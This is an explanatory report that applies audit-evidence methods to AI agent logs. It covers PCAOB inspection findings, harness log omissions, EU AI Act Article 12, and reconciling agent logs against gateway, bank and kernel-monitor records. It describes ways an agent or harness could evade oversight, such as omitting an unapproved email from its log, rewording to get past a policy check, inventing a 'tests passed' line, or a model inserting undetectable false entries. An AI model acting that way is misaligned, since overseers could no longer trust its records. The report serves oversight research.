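Auditors of larger US public companies have to do much of this work anyway, because they also give an opinion on the company's internal control over financial reporting, in what the PCAOB calls an integrated audit. Relying on the same controls for the year's reports may then take little extra work. Testing controls may also be the only practical choice where there are no separate documents to check a report against.

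General controls can preserve a faulty report, so someone still has to test the report's logic at least once. In the example, the wholesaler's change procedures could work perfectly while the system replaced invoice dates as designed. Controls that the auditor tests before year end also need a later check. The 2013 alert describes an audit team that only questioned staff to cover a six-month gap, even for higher-risk controls. The alert also warns that finding no errors in the accounts does not prove that a control works, since there may have been none to catch.

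### What inspectors find

PCAOB inspectors review a selection of each firm's audits and have repeatedly found weak testing of company reports. The 2013 alert cites 2010 inspections of eight large US firms. In 46 of the 309 integrated audits inspected (15%), the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion on internal control. In 39 of those 46, it also lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the financial statements. These figures include failures of every kind, but the staff list insufficient testing of controls over system data and reports among the frequent ones.

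The alert describes firms that did not test the general controls over the programs that produced a report, or the logic or parameters of the query. Other firms found that general controls were ineffective but did nothing else to test the tools that produced the company's spreadsheets and reports. In some audits, the firm tested the general controls, but the company's reports came from customised queries that those controls didn't cover. For instance, the wholesaler might have strong controls over its order system while an analyst produces the year-end list with her own query, which nobody else has reviewed.

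According to the 2024 staff report, about 17% of the comment forms in each of the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles cited auditors for not doing enough to test the accuracy and completeness of company information or similar data, or the controls over them. A comment form is the inspectors' first notice to a firm of a problem, so the 17% is a share of those notices, not of all audits.

The software company Uplink gives a higher figure. Its undated post *The Most Widespread Audit Failure* says that failures to evaluate the completeness and accuracy of data or reports account for over 35% of publicly disclosed audit deficiencies. Uplink made this count itself from firms' public inspection reports, and it sells software meant to help with the problem, so the PCAOB's figure is safer to use.

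One failure in the 2024 report was that, in some audits, the firm had not done enough to test whether the lists it used to select items for detailed tests were complete, even for accounts with a significant risk of error.

Inspectors also found that some auditors had not tested the accuracy and completeness of data that aren't in the accounts. An oil company's estimate of its reserves can affect the value of its assets, and a pension liability depends on the ages and years of service of the people in the plan. If the wholesaler's records understate its employees' ages, a specialist can apply the right formula and still get the wrong liability.

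Some auditors also overlooked information from outside firms that process transactions for the company. These firms often hire their own auditor to report on their controls, and the report's conclusions may depend on each client operating certain controls itself. In one case, a company used an outside firm to process and record its revenue. The company's auditor relied on controls over the resulting data but never tested whether the company operated the controls that the report's conclusions depended on.

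## What an agent log records and what it leaves out

An auditor who doubts the wholesaler's list of unpaid invoices can check it against delivery notes or the bank statement. Many of an agent's actions leave no documents like these. If the invoice agent asks for a personnel file and the harness refuses, the agent log may be the only record of the request. An examiner who relies on that log needs to know how the harness writes entries and where they can go missing.

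### From the model's reply to the log entry

An agent's loop of model replies and tool calls can last for a handful of calls or thousands of steps, according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026). For the $1,200 payment against order 7731, one turn of the loop looks like this:

1. The harness sends the model the conversation so far, including the supplier's invoice.
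2. The model replies with some text and a request to pay $1,200.
3. The harness checks that the request has the right format.
4. The harness passes the request to the payment gateway and receives an answer.
5. The harness adds the answer to the conversation, perhaps in shortened form, and sends everything to the model again.

The harness writes the request and the answer to its log. The log isn't guaranteed to match the conversation, because the harness's programmers chose which messages to save, when to save them and at what length.

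The most detailed evidence on missing entries comes from *Hearsay* (2026), a preprint by Dai, Yang and colleagues. They ran five open-source coding harnesses on fourteen software-repair tasks and kept a separate record of everything that passed between each harness and its model. One of the harnesses, SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call per reply. If a reply contains several calls, or a call with an argument SWE-agent doesn't accept, SWE-agent discards the reply and sends the model an error message telling it to try again. The log keeps neither the rejected calls nor the error message.

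When a tool returns a long result, the log may hold more or less text than the model received. Another harness, cline, sometimes cut a tool's output to 8,000 characters before sending it to the model but logged the full text. If a supplier's new bank details came after the cutoff, someone reading the log could wrongly conclude that the model had read them. In other runs, cline logged a shorter copy of a file than the model had received.

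A crash or a time limit can cut off the end of a run's log. Dai and colleagues found that 14 final entries were missing across 365 records because a harness never wrote them. If a payment agent's log is cut off this way, it may omit a payment that the bank has already made.

An agent can hand part of its task to a second agent, called a subagent. The subagent has its own conversation, which is recorded in a separate file. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) proposes a format with one log per session, in which the field linking a subagent's session to its parent is optional. Without that link, an examiner may have a subagent's payments in one file and no way to tell which task they belonged to.

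When a conversation grows longer than the model can read at once, the harness replaces the older part with a summary or starts a new session. In two of the runs that Dai and colleagues studied, the aider harness kept this summary only in memory, so the logs lack text that later steps depended on.

Finally, a tool call can start a program whose own actions the log may not record. Suppose an agent runs a month-end script that sends 40 payments. The harness has logged every tool call accurately, but an examiner looking for payments will find one command instead of 40 transfers.

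### Complete compared with what?

The last example shows why a completeness test needs a defined population, meaning the full set of items the record should contain. The population is obvious for the wholesaler's sales, but an agent's log could be tested against several populations, and it can be complete for one and badly incomplete for another.

| Population | What it includes | What it misses |
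|---|---|---|
| Model calls | Every reply, including rejected requests and summaries | What a program did after the harness started it |
| Tool calls | The actions that the model requested | Automatic retries by the harness, and work inside scripts |
| Processes started and files changed | Scripts and background programs | Changes on other companies' computers, and the model's reasons |
| External effects, such as payments and emails | The results that outsiders notice | Blocked attempts, and reading confidential data without changing it |

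In an invented example, an agent has 212 invoices to pay in a day. The model makes 220 payment requests because the harness rejects eight for a formatting error, and the model corrects and resends them. One payment goes through but times out at the gateway, so the harness automatically sends it again and the bank makes 213 payments. The log has one entry for each of the 212 requests the harness accepted.

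If the population is accepted tool calls, the log is complete. If it is all the requests the model made, the log contains 212 of 220, or 96.4%. If it is payments the bank made, the log contains 212 of 213, or 99.5%, and the missing item is the duplicate payment that an auditor would most want to find.

SWE-agent's log has the same ambiguity. In 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and unmodified SWE-agent software, the model sent 412 tool calls, and 37 of them, spread across 19 runs, are absent from the saved records. SWE-agent refused 21 of these because they arrived together with other calls and 14 because they included an argument it doesn't accept. Dai and colleagues could not explain the other two. The records may therefore include nearly every command SWE-agent carried out, but they omit 9% of the calls the model tried to make.

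A log that leaves out attempts can leave out important evidence. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, changes the text, and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the email that went out, an examiner can't tell whether it was a routine message or a way around the policy. They define the population as the set of actions that matter to a policy, including tool calls, external requests, file operations, database queries, approvals and handovers to other agents. This rule is sensible for other purposes too, because the examiner has to settle the question before choosing the population.

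The same paper acknowledges that a log with no entry for an approval is still ambiguous, because either nobody gave the approval or the harness didn't record it. The paper suggests explicit markers at the start and end of each phase, so that a missing approval step would at least look different from an unrecorded one.

### The fields an entry needs

The auditor's test of precision and detail also applies to agent logs. An entry that reads "payment tool called, success" may be accurate, and a log of such entries may be complete, but neither would show that the right supplier received $1,200. Nian and colleagues distinguish between covering an action and recording enough detail to reconstruct it. A log that records a database call without the query or the returned data covers the call, but nobody can reconstruct it from the log.

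For the payment against order 7731, the entry needs at least the following:

| Field | What to record | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The account number as sent | A supplier's name stays the same when somebody changes its bank details |
| Amount | The figure, the currency and the order number | The examiner can add up the day's payments and compare them with the bank's debit |
| File fingerprint | A code calculated from the whole invoice file | A file name doesn't reveal that somebody replaced the file afterwards |
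| Time | Separate times for the approval, the request and the result | The order of events decides whether the approval came first |
| Identity | The agent, whoever assigned the task, and the approver | Several people and agents may share one set of bank credentials |
| Software version | The versions of the model, the harness and its settings | A test of the March log says little about December if the software changed |

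A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a standard formula calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a different code, so an examiner can check whether the invoice on file today is the one the model read.

Existing logs often lack some of these fields. *AgentLogs* (2026) is a dataset of coding-agent sessions on the software platform GitHub, with more than 28 million tool calls between May 2025 and September 2026. It doesn't identify the model for 25.3% of sessions. The session record often lacks the text that triggered the work, and the dataset doesn't link saved code changes to the log entries for the actions that produced them. Nearly all the sessions come from one product, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, so the percentage may not apply to other agents.

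A log may name the wrong model, because some gateways pass a request to a substitute, for example when the first choice is unavailable. According to *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026), the gateway's log identifies the model that answered but not the task, while the harness's own transcript records the task but not which model the gateway chose. Neither records whether anyone accepted the finished work.

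### What Article 12 and the draft formats ask for

Article 12 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be built so that they can record events automatically over their lifetime. High-risk uses include employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. An agent that pays a wholesaler's suppliers would probably fall outside the category.

Article 12 defines the events a log must cover by their purpose. According to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 12*, they are events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and monitoring its use by the organisations that deploy it. Only remote biometric identification systems have a list of minimum contents, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* summarises as when somebody used the system, the database it searched, the data that matched and who verified the result.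 For other high-risk systems, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. The article doesn't require anyone to test whether the log is complete.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, the National Law Review reports. The new deadline is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices.

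*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that Article 12 logs need to record more than inputs, outputs, tool calls and version numbers when people and AI systems share work, because many failures come from unclear roles or from people not exercising oversight. A log might record that a clerk approved the $1,200 payment without recording whether she opened the invoice.

Proposed formats for agent logs differ on how much content to keep. *Agentic process evidence* recommends a full record of prompts, the model's reasoning, replies, and the arguments and results of tool calls, but notes that such a log doesn't yet establish the outcome of the session. To protect personal data, Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* (2026) forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log and records the details of a tool call only as a fingerprint. Its twelve required fields include a time, an agent identifier,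 a software version, an action type and an outcome.

An examiner who already knows a payment's exact details could use the fingerprint to confirm it, but not to read the recipient, add up the day's payments or search for payments above a limit. Sharif allows the operator to keep the raw data in a separate system, and an auditor would need access to that system as well as the log.

His draft is stronger on missing entries. For high-risk systems, the harness or another recorder must write one entry before any payment or other external change, and a second entry with the result. If the harness crashed during a payment, the first entry would survive and the missing second one would be a warning. The draft also requires a recovery entry after a crash to document the gap. Each parallel branch of an agent's work gets its own session, and the parent's log must refer to it. A closing entry should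 give the total number of records.

The draft recommends keeping logs for 12 months for high-risk systems and six months for others. Six months is too short for an annual audit, since an auditor who arrives in January could no longer test a payment made on 3 March.

*Agent Audit Trail* is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It expires in February 2027 and does not have the status of a standard. It still gives August 2026 as the Act's start date, and it wrongly states that Article 12(2) requires logs to conform to recognised standards.

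### What existing harnesses keep

Dai and colleagues also examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, which are published harnesses or toolkits for building them, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenHands. None kept a protected log that an outsider could check against something the framework did not write itself. Three had a partial version, an audit log that the software only adds to, but a reader still has to trust the software that wrote it. The other thirteen lacked even a partial version.

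The frameworks' session records, rated separately, did no better. Fourteen frameworks either kept no lasting record or rewrote or deleted their records in normal operation. This may serve a good purpose, such as saving space or letting a user go back a step, but a later examiner finds at most the final version.

The language model Claude Sonnet 5 did the scoring, reading each framework three times for each property. A score counted only if it cited a real file and line. DeepSeek, a model from another company, also found no framework with a checkable log. Human reviewers agreed with 26 of the 33 scores they sampled, just under the researchers' 80% target, but the sample included no scores on checkable logs. Reviewers later checked one of those, for aider, because the two models' scores for it differed, and ruled that aider had no qualifying log. The study also leaves out harnesses whose source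 code is not public, such as Claude Code. The result applies to the software as published, and an operator can add a separate record, such as the wholesaler's payment gateway.

The researchers then counted how often a log that nobody had tampered with would mislead a reader. They classed a record as misleading if the harness had dropped something the model wrote, or had saved its own text as though the model had written it. Of 365 records, 33 were misleading, about 9%.

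The rate differed greatly between harnesses. Of SWE-agent's 84 records, 31 were misleading, compared with two of the 281 from the other four harnesses. The rate also depended on the model. SWE-agent produced misleading records in 4 of 28 cases with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek's model and 15 of 28 with GPT-5.5, which more often sent calls that the harness rejects. The GPT-5.5 figure is slightly low because the matching rule caught only 15 of the 19 records with missing calls. An operator who tests a log and then changes the model therefore needs to test it again, even if the harness stays the same.

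### Whether a careful reader notices

An examiner who has only the log can still read it closely. Dai and colleagues tested how far close reading can go by giving three models the records of 140 runs. They added two files they had made themselves to each record: the output of the failing test before the run and the final change to the code. The models had to explain what the agent did and name the fault in the software.

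With the log, Claude Sonnet 5 named the fault in 91% of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 74%, as judged by a majority of three model graders, which included DeepSeek V4 Pro itself and a smaller Claude model. With only the final code, none of them exceeded 17%. The log accounts for only part of these scores, since Sonnet 5 reached 64% with the researchers' two files alone. Sonnet 5 had also driven the agent in these runs, but it still scored 83% and 88% on runs driven by other companies' models.

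The readers were much worse at judging their own evidence. They said that between 87% and 96% of the passages they cited had support beyond the agent's own words, but by the researchers' rule only 41% to 69% did. Even that rule accepts tool results that the harness recorded. Only 16% to 22% of the citations pointed to anything the harness had not written.

For the next test, the researchers made altered copies of 115 records, each with one message removed, rewritten or invented. The readers saw one copy at a time and had to decide whether somebody had altered it. Twenty human volunteers did the same. Three of them judged each copy, and the majority verdict counted. The last two columns of the table apply the likelihood ratio for an examiner who initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a record is altered.

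| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean copies flagged | Suspicion after a flag | Suspicion after no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.7% | 5.2% | 51% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.7% | 20.0% | 21% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.2% | 41.7% | 18% | 3% |
| Human panel | 36.5% | 9.6% | 30% | 7% |

Claude was the most useful reader, but it missed half of the alterations. Gemini caught more only because it flagged so many records, including two in five of the clean ones. As the last column shows, if Claude reads a log and finds nothing wrong, an auditor's 10% suspicion that the log was altered falls only to about 6%. The volunteers came from the researchers' own institution, and people who investigate such logs for a living might do better.

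Every reader noticed missing messages less often than invented ones. Claude flagged 39% of the copies with a message removed and 66% of those with one added. The human panel flagged 35% and 46%.

Another test was closer to the case where the harness itself writes a false log. The researchers modified aider to leave the model's first reply out of the log in 14 runs and to add a sentence claiming that every test had passed in another 14. They asked Claude directly whether each record was faithful. It rejected all 14 records with the invented sentence because they contained no test output to support it. But it rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones, a difference too small to be useful. DeepSeek's model did worse, rejecting more of the honest records than of those with a missing reply.

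The result also depended on the question. When the researchers asked Claude only what happened in the run, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report all 14 times. An examiner should therefore not treat a requested summary of a log as a check of the log.

A missing message is hard to notice because the entries around it can still fit together. Some gaps are visible in the log, such as a tool call with no result, a session with no closing entry, or a reference to a subagent's session for which no file exists. Numbering the entries can reveal others. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on a European Commission forum by the maker of a log-signing tool, gives the example of a record that contains entries 0 and 2 but no entry 1.

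But the harness usually assigns an entry's number when it saves the entry. SWE-agent never saved the calls it rejected, so no number would have been skipped. It didn't save its error messages either, so the log contained no unanswered requests. A model's next message might mention the rejection, for example by apologizing for sending two calls at once, but in the GPT-5.5 runs under SWE-agent, the model sent tool calls without any text. Those logs show the successful calls, and only a record from outside the harness can reveal the rejected ones.

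## Comparing the agent log with a record the agent did not write

An auditor's tracing tests also work on an agent log if someone else recorded the same events. The agent and its harness must be unable to alter that outside record, which could be a bank's list of the payments it made.

In a two-way reconciliation, the examiner traces payments in both directions between the bank's records and the agent log to find those that appear in only one. If a payment appears in both, the examiner can compare the amounts and recipients.

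### Outside records and what they cover

An operator may already have several outside records, each covering a different kind of action.

| Outside record | Actions it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Mail gateway, the server that outgoing email passes through | Each email's sender account, recipient and time, and perhaps a fingerprint of each attachment | Whether anyone approved the email |
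| Authorization server, which issues permissions to programs | Each permission, who approved it and when | Whether the agent used the permission |
| Payment processor or bank | Each payment, with its amount and recipient | Which invoice the agent had read, and blocked requests that never arrived |
| Cloud provider's log | Requests to rented computers and storage, such as deleting a stored file | What a program does inside a rented computer |
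| Model provider's copy of calls | The text sent to the model and its replies | What the harness did with a reply |
| Process and file monitor | Programs started and files read or changed on one computer | Actions on other companies' computers |

For many claims, the examiner needs more than one record that the agent did not write. For example, to find out whether the agent made only approved payments, the examiner needs the bank's record of the payments and the authorization server's record of the approvals.

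Recent research has focused most on process and file monitors. Every program on a Linux computer has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or start another program. With a technique called eBPF, an administrator can attach small monitoring programs to the kernel that detect these requests regardless of what the harness logs. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that marks the agent's process and passes the mark to every program it starts, every file those programs write and every program that later reads one of the files. If the agent writes a script on Monday and a separate program reads it on Tuesday, the monitor can still connect that program to the agent. In a controlled test, it reconstructed a chain of this kind that was missing from the application's own trace.

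The monitor records only operations that succeed, so a blocked attempt to open a personnel file would leave no entry. It covers processes and ordinary files but not network traffic. If the agent runs the month-end script that sends 40 payments, the monitor can show that the script ran, but only records from the payment gateway or the bank can show the 40 transfers. A mark means that the agent may have influenced a program or file, and Cui and colleagues deliberately mark too much rather than too little.

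Other monitors also connect each action to the model reply that led to it. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and Hu, 2025) captures kernel events and the traffic between the harness and the model, and matches them partly by using a second language model. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, object that this approach fails when an action happens later or in an unrelated process. Their tool attaches a label to each model exchange and carries the label through processes and files.

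Some proposals would create new outside records. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a separate component that must sign every call that uses the agent's credentials. It logs each call it signs or refuses, so its record includes the refused attempts that a bank never sees. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that a service receiving a call from the agent sign a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time and fingerprints of the input and output. The service would encrypt the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. The owner could then check the agent's work without trusting the company that runs the agent.

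### Fixing the claim before reading the records

An examiner with all these records still has to decide which ones matter. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, propose settling this before anyone opens a record. They extend the work of Nian and colleagues, which asked whether one action complied with a policy, to claims about many actions. A claim is auditable if it specifies four things:

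- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that the examiner needs and can obtain, with the name of whoever writes each one
- the decision rule that turns those records into a verdict

The claim "Our agent is safe" has none of these, so no record could show whether it is true. Zhao and colleagues take the idea from assurance engagements, in which a practitioner reports on someone else's claim. Under the international standard for these engagements, the practitioner checks beforehand whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence can be obtained. Fixing the scope early also prevents an operator from narrowing it after an exception turns up.

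Under the decision rule, a claim that every action met a policy is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that each one met the policy. It is contradicted if the records show that even one action in scope violated the policy. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the examiner has to name the missing record.

### Five sets of records about emails in March

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the method with records they constructed for teaching, without running an agent. In their example, a firm's agent reads and summarises a folder of documents and emails documents. The firm states that "a person approves every external email".

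They rewrite this as a claim about policy P-7, version 3, for the period from 1 to 31 March 2026. The policy requires a signed-in person to approve a grant before the agent sends any email with an attachment outside the firm. The grant is a permission from the authorization server, and it must name the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. The new claim is narrower than the firm's statement. It leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve a batch of documents for one recipient in a single grant.

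The examiner needs the agent log, the authorization server's log of grants and the mail gateway's log of deliveries. Every external email has to pass through the gateway, which calculates each attachment's fingerprint itself.

| State | Records | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's settings | The March claim is undecidable |
| B | All three logs agree about email tx-19 | This email met the policy |
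| C | Email tx-23 went out, but no grant covers it | The March claim is contradicted |
| D | The log of grants is missing for the hour when the agent sent tx-31 | This email is undecidable |
| E | The gateway has four emails and the agent log has three | The fourth email is undecidable |

In State A, the settings let the agent email any address and include an approval step. The settings show what the agent could do but contain no record of emails in March.

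In State B, the server recorded at 10:02:11 that a user called Alvarez approved a grant. The gateway delivered tx-19 at 10:02:15, and the recipient and fingerprint match in all three logs. Matching this one email to a grant isn't enough to support the March claim, because the examiner still has to match every other delivery.

In State C, the agent emailed an attachment to a press address. Its log contains Alvarez's confirmation from the chat window, but the authorization server has no matching grant. The agent's own interface wrote the record of that confirmation. The example follows an Internet-Draft on identity for AI agents, under which such confirmations are not authorization by themselves. The records therefore contradict the March claim, provided that the server's log is complete for the time when somebody could have issued the grant. They do not show whether Alvarez wanted the email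 sent.

State D also lacks a grant, but a storage migration destroyed the server's log for the relevant hour. Somebody may have approved tx-31 properly, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. The lost log is a separate finding about the firm's record-keeping.

In State E, the agent log has a valid signature, but the gateway recorded an email from the agent's account that is not in the log. The agent may have sent it by a route that bypasses the log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. No grant covers the email, so if the agent sent it, it violated the policy. If the gateway had recorded which program connected to it, the examiner could tell whether the agent sent the email.

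### Why a log written only by the audited party cannot support the claim

Zhao and colleagues prove that the examiner in State E could not have reached "supported" from the agent log alone, however carefully anyone read it. The proof rests on a simple model of who can write what:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records. It may leave out an action but never records one that did not happen.
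- An independent writer, such as the mail gateway, accurately records whatever passes through it. The audited party cannot change or forge its records.
- If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's owner gave it.
- A complete record contains every event of its kind in the period.

They also require the decision rule to be sound. It may answer "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. The argument then takes five steps:

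1. Suppose the agent log lists three emails in March, and a valid grant covers each one.
2. In one possible history, the agent sent only those three emails, so the claim is true.
3. In another, it also sent a fourth email without a grant and left it out of the log, so the claim is false.
4. The agent log is identical in both histories, so a rule that reads only this log must give the same answer in both.
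5. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. The only sound answer is "undecidable".

The same argument works for a log with three million entries, because it could still omit an email. Signing the entries doesn't help either, since the omitted email would leave them unchanged. An outside record helps only if sending that email would have changed the record. The gateway's log meets this condition if every external email has to pass through the gateway, but not if the agent can also send mail through a personal account.

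Approvals also need an independent record. If only the agent records them, the examiner can't tell from the log whether anyone gave them. The independent record also has to show what was approved. If the authorization server records that Alvarez approved an email but omits the recipient, the examiner can't tell whether he approved sending it to the press.

The claim covers every email, so one exception refutes it. If the examiner establishes that the agent sent tx-23 and that no grant covered it, the claim is false whatever other logs are missing. The examiner does need a complete log of grants to show that there was no grant for tx-23.

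The assumption that logs never contain actions that did not happen sometimes fails, for example when a harness returns a simulated reply. Dropping this assumption makes a claim no easier to support, because it only adds histories that fit the same log. But it does weaken the refutation. In State C, the gateway shows that the email went out, but only the agent's own entry shows that the agent sent it. The assumption that outside writers are accurate can also fail, as it did when Wirecard's trustee signed letters that Wirecard had drafted.

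The proof also deals with certainty, while auditors work with probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10% chance that the agent sent an unapproved email, and that the log would omit such an email half the time. If the examiner reads the log and finds no violations, that chance falls to about 5%. It would fall to about 0.1% if the log omitted only 1% of such emails, and stay at 10% if the log omitted all of them. How much a clean log should reassure the examiner therefore depends on its omission rate, which the examiner cannot learn from the log alone. An examiner can estimate the rate by reconciling the log with an outside record for a sample of past periods.

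Zhao and colleagues did not test their method. They suggest an experiment in which researchers would plant known violations, delete fields or whole records, and count how often examiners reach the right verdict.

### A second record beside the harness

*Hearsay*, a preprint by Dai and colleagues, reports a similar experiment on real harnesses, but it tested whether somebody had altered a log rather than whether an agent had followed a policy. The preprint uses "ledger" to mean a separate record of each run, not a company's general ledger.

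A harness has to send text to the model and act on the computer, whatever it logs, and the researchers recorded both. They routed all traffic with the model through a proxy, a program that copied each request and reply. A monitor recorded every program that started and every file that changed. The researchers also copied the harness's log as the harness wrote it, so that they could detect any later edit.

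A program then splits the harness's log into units, each of which is a piece of model text, the arguments of a tool call or a tool result. It compares the two records in both directions:

- It looks for each unit from the ledger in the log. A missing unit is an omission.
- It looks for each unit from the log in the ledger. A unit with no counterpart is either an invention or a changed entry.

The first trial used the falsified aider logs from the reader tests. The comparison found all 14 missing replies and all 14 invented sentences.

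These comparisons use the copied model traffic. The researchers did not reconcile the ledger's entries for programs and files because those entries usually have no counterpart in the log. The test therefore covers only one of the populations in the previous section, model calls.

### How many altered records the comparison found

The researchers then ran the comparison under increasingly realistic conditions, on records altered in the same three ways as those the readers had judged.

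| Test | Altered records found | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with Claude Sonnet 5, using rules written for these runs and with the originals available | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| Runs with DeepSeek's model, each record read alone | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 of 115 after further exemptions |
| Runs with GPT-5.5 on three harnesses, with the rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
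| Runs with GPT-5.5 on the other two harnesses, added later | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The GPT-5.5 runs on three harnesses are the best evidence, because the researchers fixed the rules and exemptions before any of those records existed. The comparison found all 19 inventions, 16 of the 17 rewritten units and 29 of the 30 omissions. The most useful reader in the earlier tests noticed about half of the alterations.

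The false-alarm column counts only log units that are missing from the ledger. The comparison also found ledger units missing from the log in 15 of the 84 unaltered records. These omissions were real, because SWE-agent had discarded those tool calls.

A rule that never raises an alarm would also score zero in the last column. To check for this, the researchers compared 199 unaltered records from the DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 tests with the ledger of a run on a different task, and the program flagged all 199.

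The DeepSeek result needs more caution because of its false alarms. A harness sometimes logs text that the model never receives, so the rules include exemptions for such text. With only the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand, the comparison wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records (32%). Most of these false alarms came from the final tool result of a run, which the harness logs but never sends to the model. The researchers had already exempted this result for one harness. After reading the records, they extended the exemption to two more harnesses and added another for aider, which left one false alarm.

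The choice of exemptions affects how much a flag should raise an examiner's suspicion. Suppose the examiner initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a log contains an invented or rewritten unit. The comparison found 66 of the 71 alterations of these kinds. A flag would raise the examiner's estimate to about 24% with the original exemptions and to about 92% with the full list.

On the other two harnesses, cline and opencode, the researchers left the rules unchanged, and the comparison missed four alterations. One of them changed a failed test to a passed one, which somebody reading the output would have found. The comparison detected the difference, but an exemption for outputs that cline shortens suppressed it. The count of 52 also depends on a correction to the scoring. The researchers' preregistered script did not read opencode's database format properly and found only three of opencode's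 eight omissions. Reading the database correctly revealed all eight.

The researchers also gave a language model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add one false unit to each of 100 records without being caught. The comparison caught all 65 attempts that used new text but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence, because it checked only whether the text appeared somewhere in the ledger, not how often. An agent log that listed one real payment twice could pass a test of this kind. A stricter version that counts repetitions caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it wrongly flagged two of 21 unaltered cline records.

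The ledger belongs to the sandbox operator, who could rewrite it. The model provider has its own copy of each call, which the operator cannot change. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs, and every one matched the ledger exactly. For cline and opencode, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, all of which matched. The researchers retrieved the 708 copies within 24 hours, so the result doesn't show whether an auditor could still get them the following January.

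The 84 runs were also short. They lasted at most seven minutes and averaged about eight model calls each. Zero false alarms in 708 calls is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.4% per call, or about four false alarms in 1,000 calls. Nobody yet knows how the method performs on an agent that works for days.

The comparison can still miss false information if the harness gives it to the model and also writes it in the log, because the model traffic and the log then match. Dai and colleagues tested this case separately with altered tool results.

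### Resolving a mismatch

The auditor should investigate an unmatched entry, which doesn't by itself prove that the agent log is wrong. Paragraph .29 of AS 1105 covers conflicts between sources, such as Wirecard's letters, and doubts about the reliability of a single source. In either case, the PCAOB expects the auditor to resolve the matter and determine whether it affects other parts of the audit. The paragraph doesn't specify which source to believe.

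Suppose, in a new example, that the wholesaler's agent log lists 212 payments for 3 March and the payment gateway lists 213. The totals differ by only one, but matching the payments individually leaves five unmatched, three in the gateway's log and two in the agent log.

| Unmatched item | What the examiner finds | Record that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway only: a second payment of $1,200 for order 7731 | After a timeout, the harness sent the payment again without logging it | The bank's list of transfers |
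| Gateway only: $310 at two seconds past midnight | The agent log dates the request 2 March | The agent log for 2 March |
| Gateway only: $6,400 with no log entry on any day | Either the agent or a clerk with the same credentials made the payment | The gateway's record of which program connected, if there is one |
| Agent log only: $950, marked successful | The harness returned a simulated reply because of a test setting | The bank's list and the harness's settings |
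| Agent log only: $2,200 just before midnight | The gateway dates the payment 4 March | The gateway's log for 4 March |

The two timing differences are harmless here, but on 31 December a difference like these could put a payment in the wrong year. The other three differences affect more than one payment. If the harness repeats payments after a timeout, it may have done so at other times, so the examiner should search the whole year for pairs of payments with the same supplier and amount. If someone left a test setting on, every entry since the setting was turned on is in doubt.

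The $6,400 payment is similar to State E. If the gateway did not record which program connected, the examiner cannot determine whether the agent log contains all of the agent's payments for 3 March. The gateway's log may still support a different claim, such as one about the total paid with those credentials. The examiner also has to reconsider any other test that relied on the agent log being complete, such as one that checked whether a person approved every large payment.

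Asking the operator for an explanation is a reasonable first step, but the Wirecard case shows that the answer needs support from another record.

Some differences recur for innocent reasons, such as cline shortening a tool result, and eventually need a standing exemption. Dai and colleagues based their exemptions on a unit's position and structure. Their first draft for aider exempted any block that contained certain diagnostic phrases, but they replaced it because an attacker could quote the phrases. An examiner should write down each exemption, test it on records other than the ones that prompted it, and report how many items it removed.

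### Cost, privacy and actions that nobody else sees

Keeping an outside record appears to add little computing overhead. Cui and colleagues measured a slowdown of 0.2% to 3.5% from their file and process monitor, and Bao and colleagues report an average below 8% for theirs. The proxy in the *Hearsay* experiments added about a millisecond per model call. With one full copy of each log included, the ledger needed 1.08 times as much storage as the logs it checked. In practice it took 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step and the researchers kept every version. Figuera measured about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time for a service to create a receipt, excluding the time to send it to a public log.

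These figures leave out most of the labour, which is writing matching rules for each log format and investigating the differences. Investigating 37 false alarms in 115 records would take a lot of work. Receipts also depend on other companies choosing to issue them. Figuera acknowledges that services have no inherent incentive to do so, and that no service had adopted his protocol when he wrote the draft in May 2026. Operators can reduce the work by starting with payments and external emails, which often have an outside record already.

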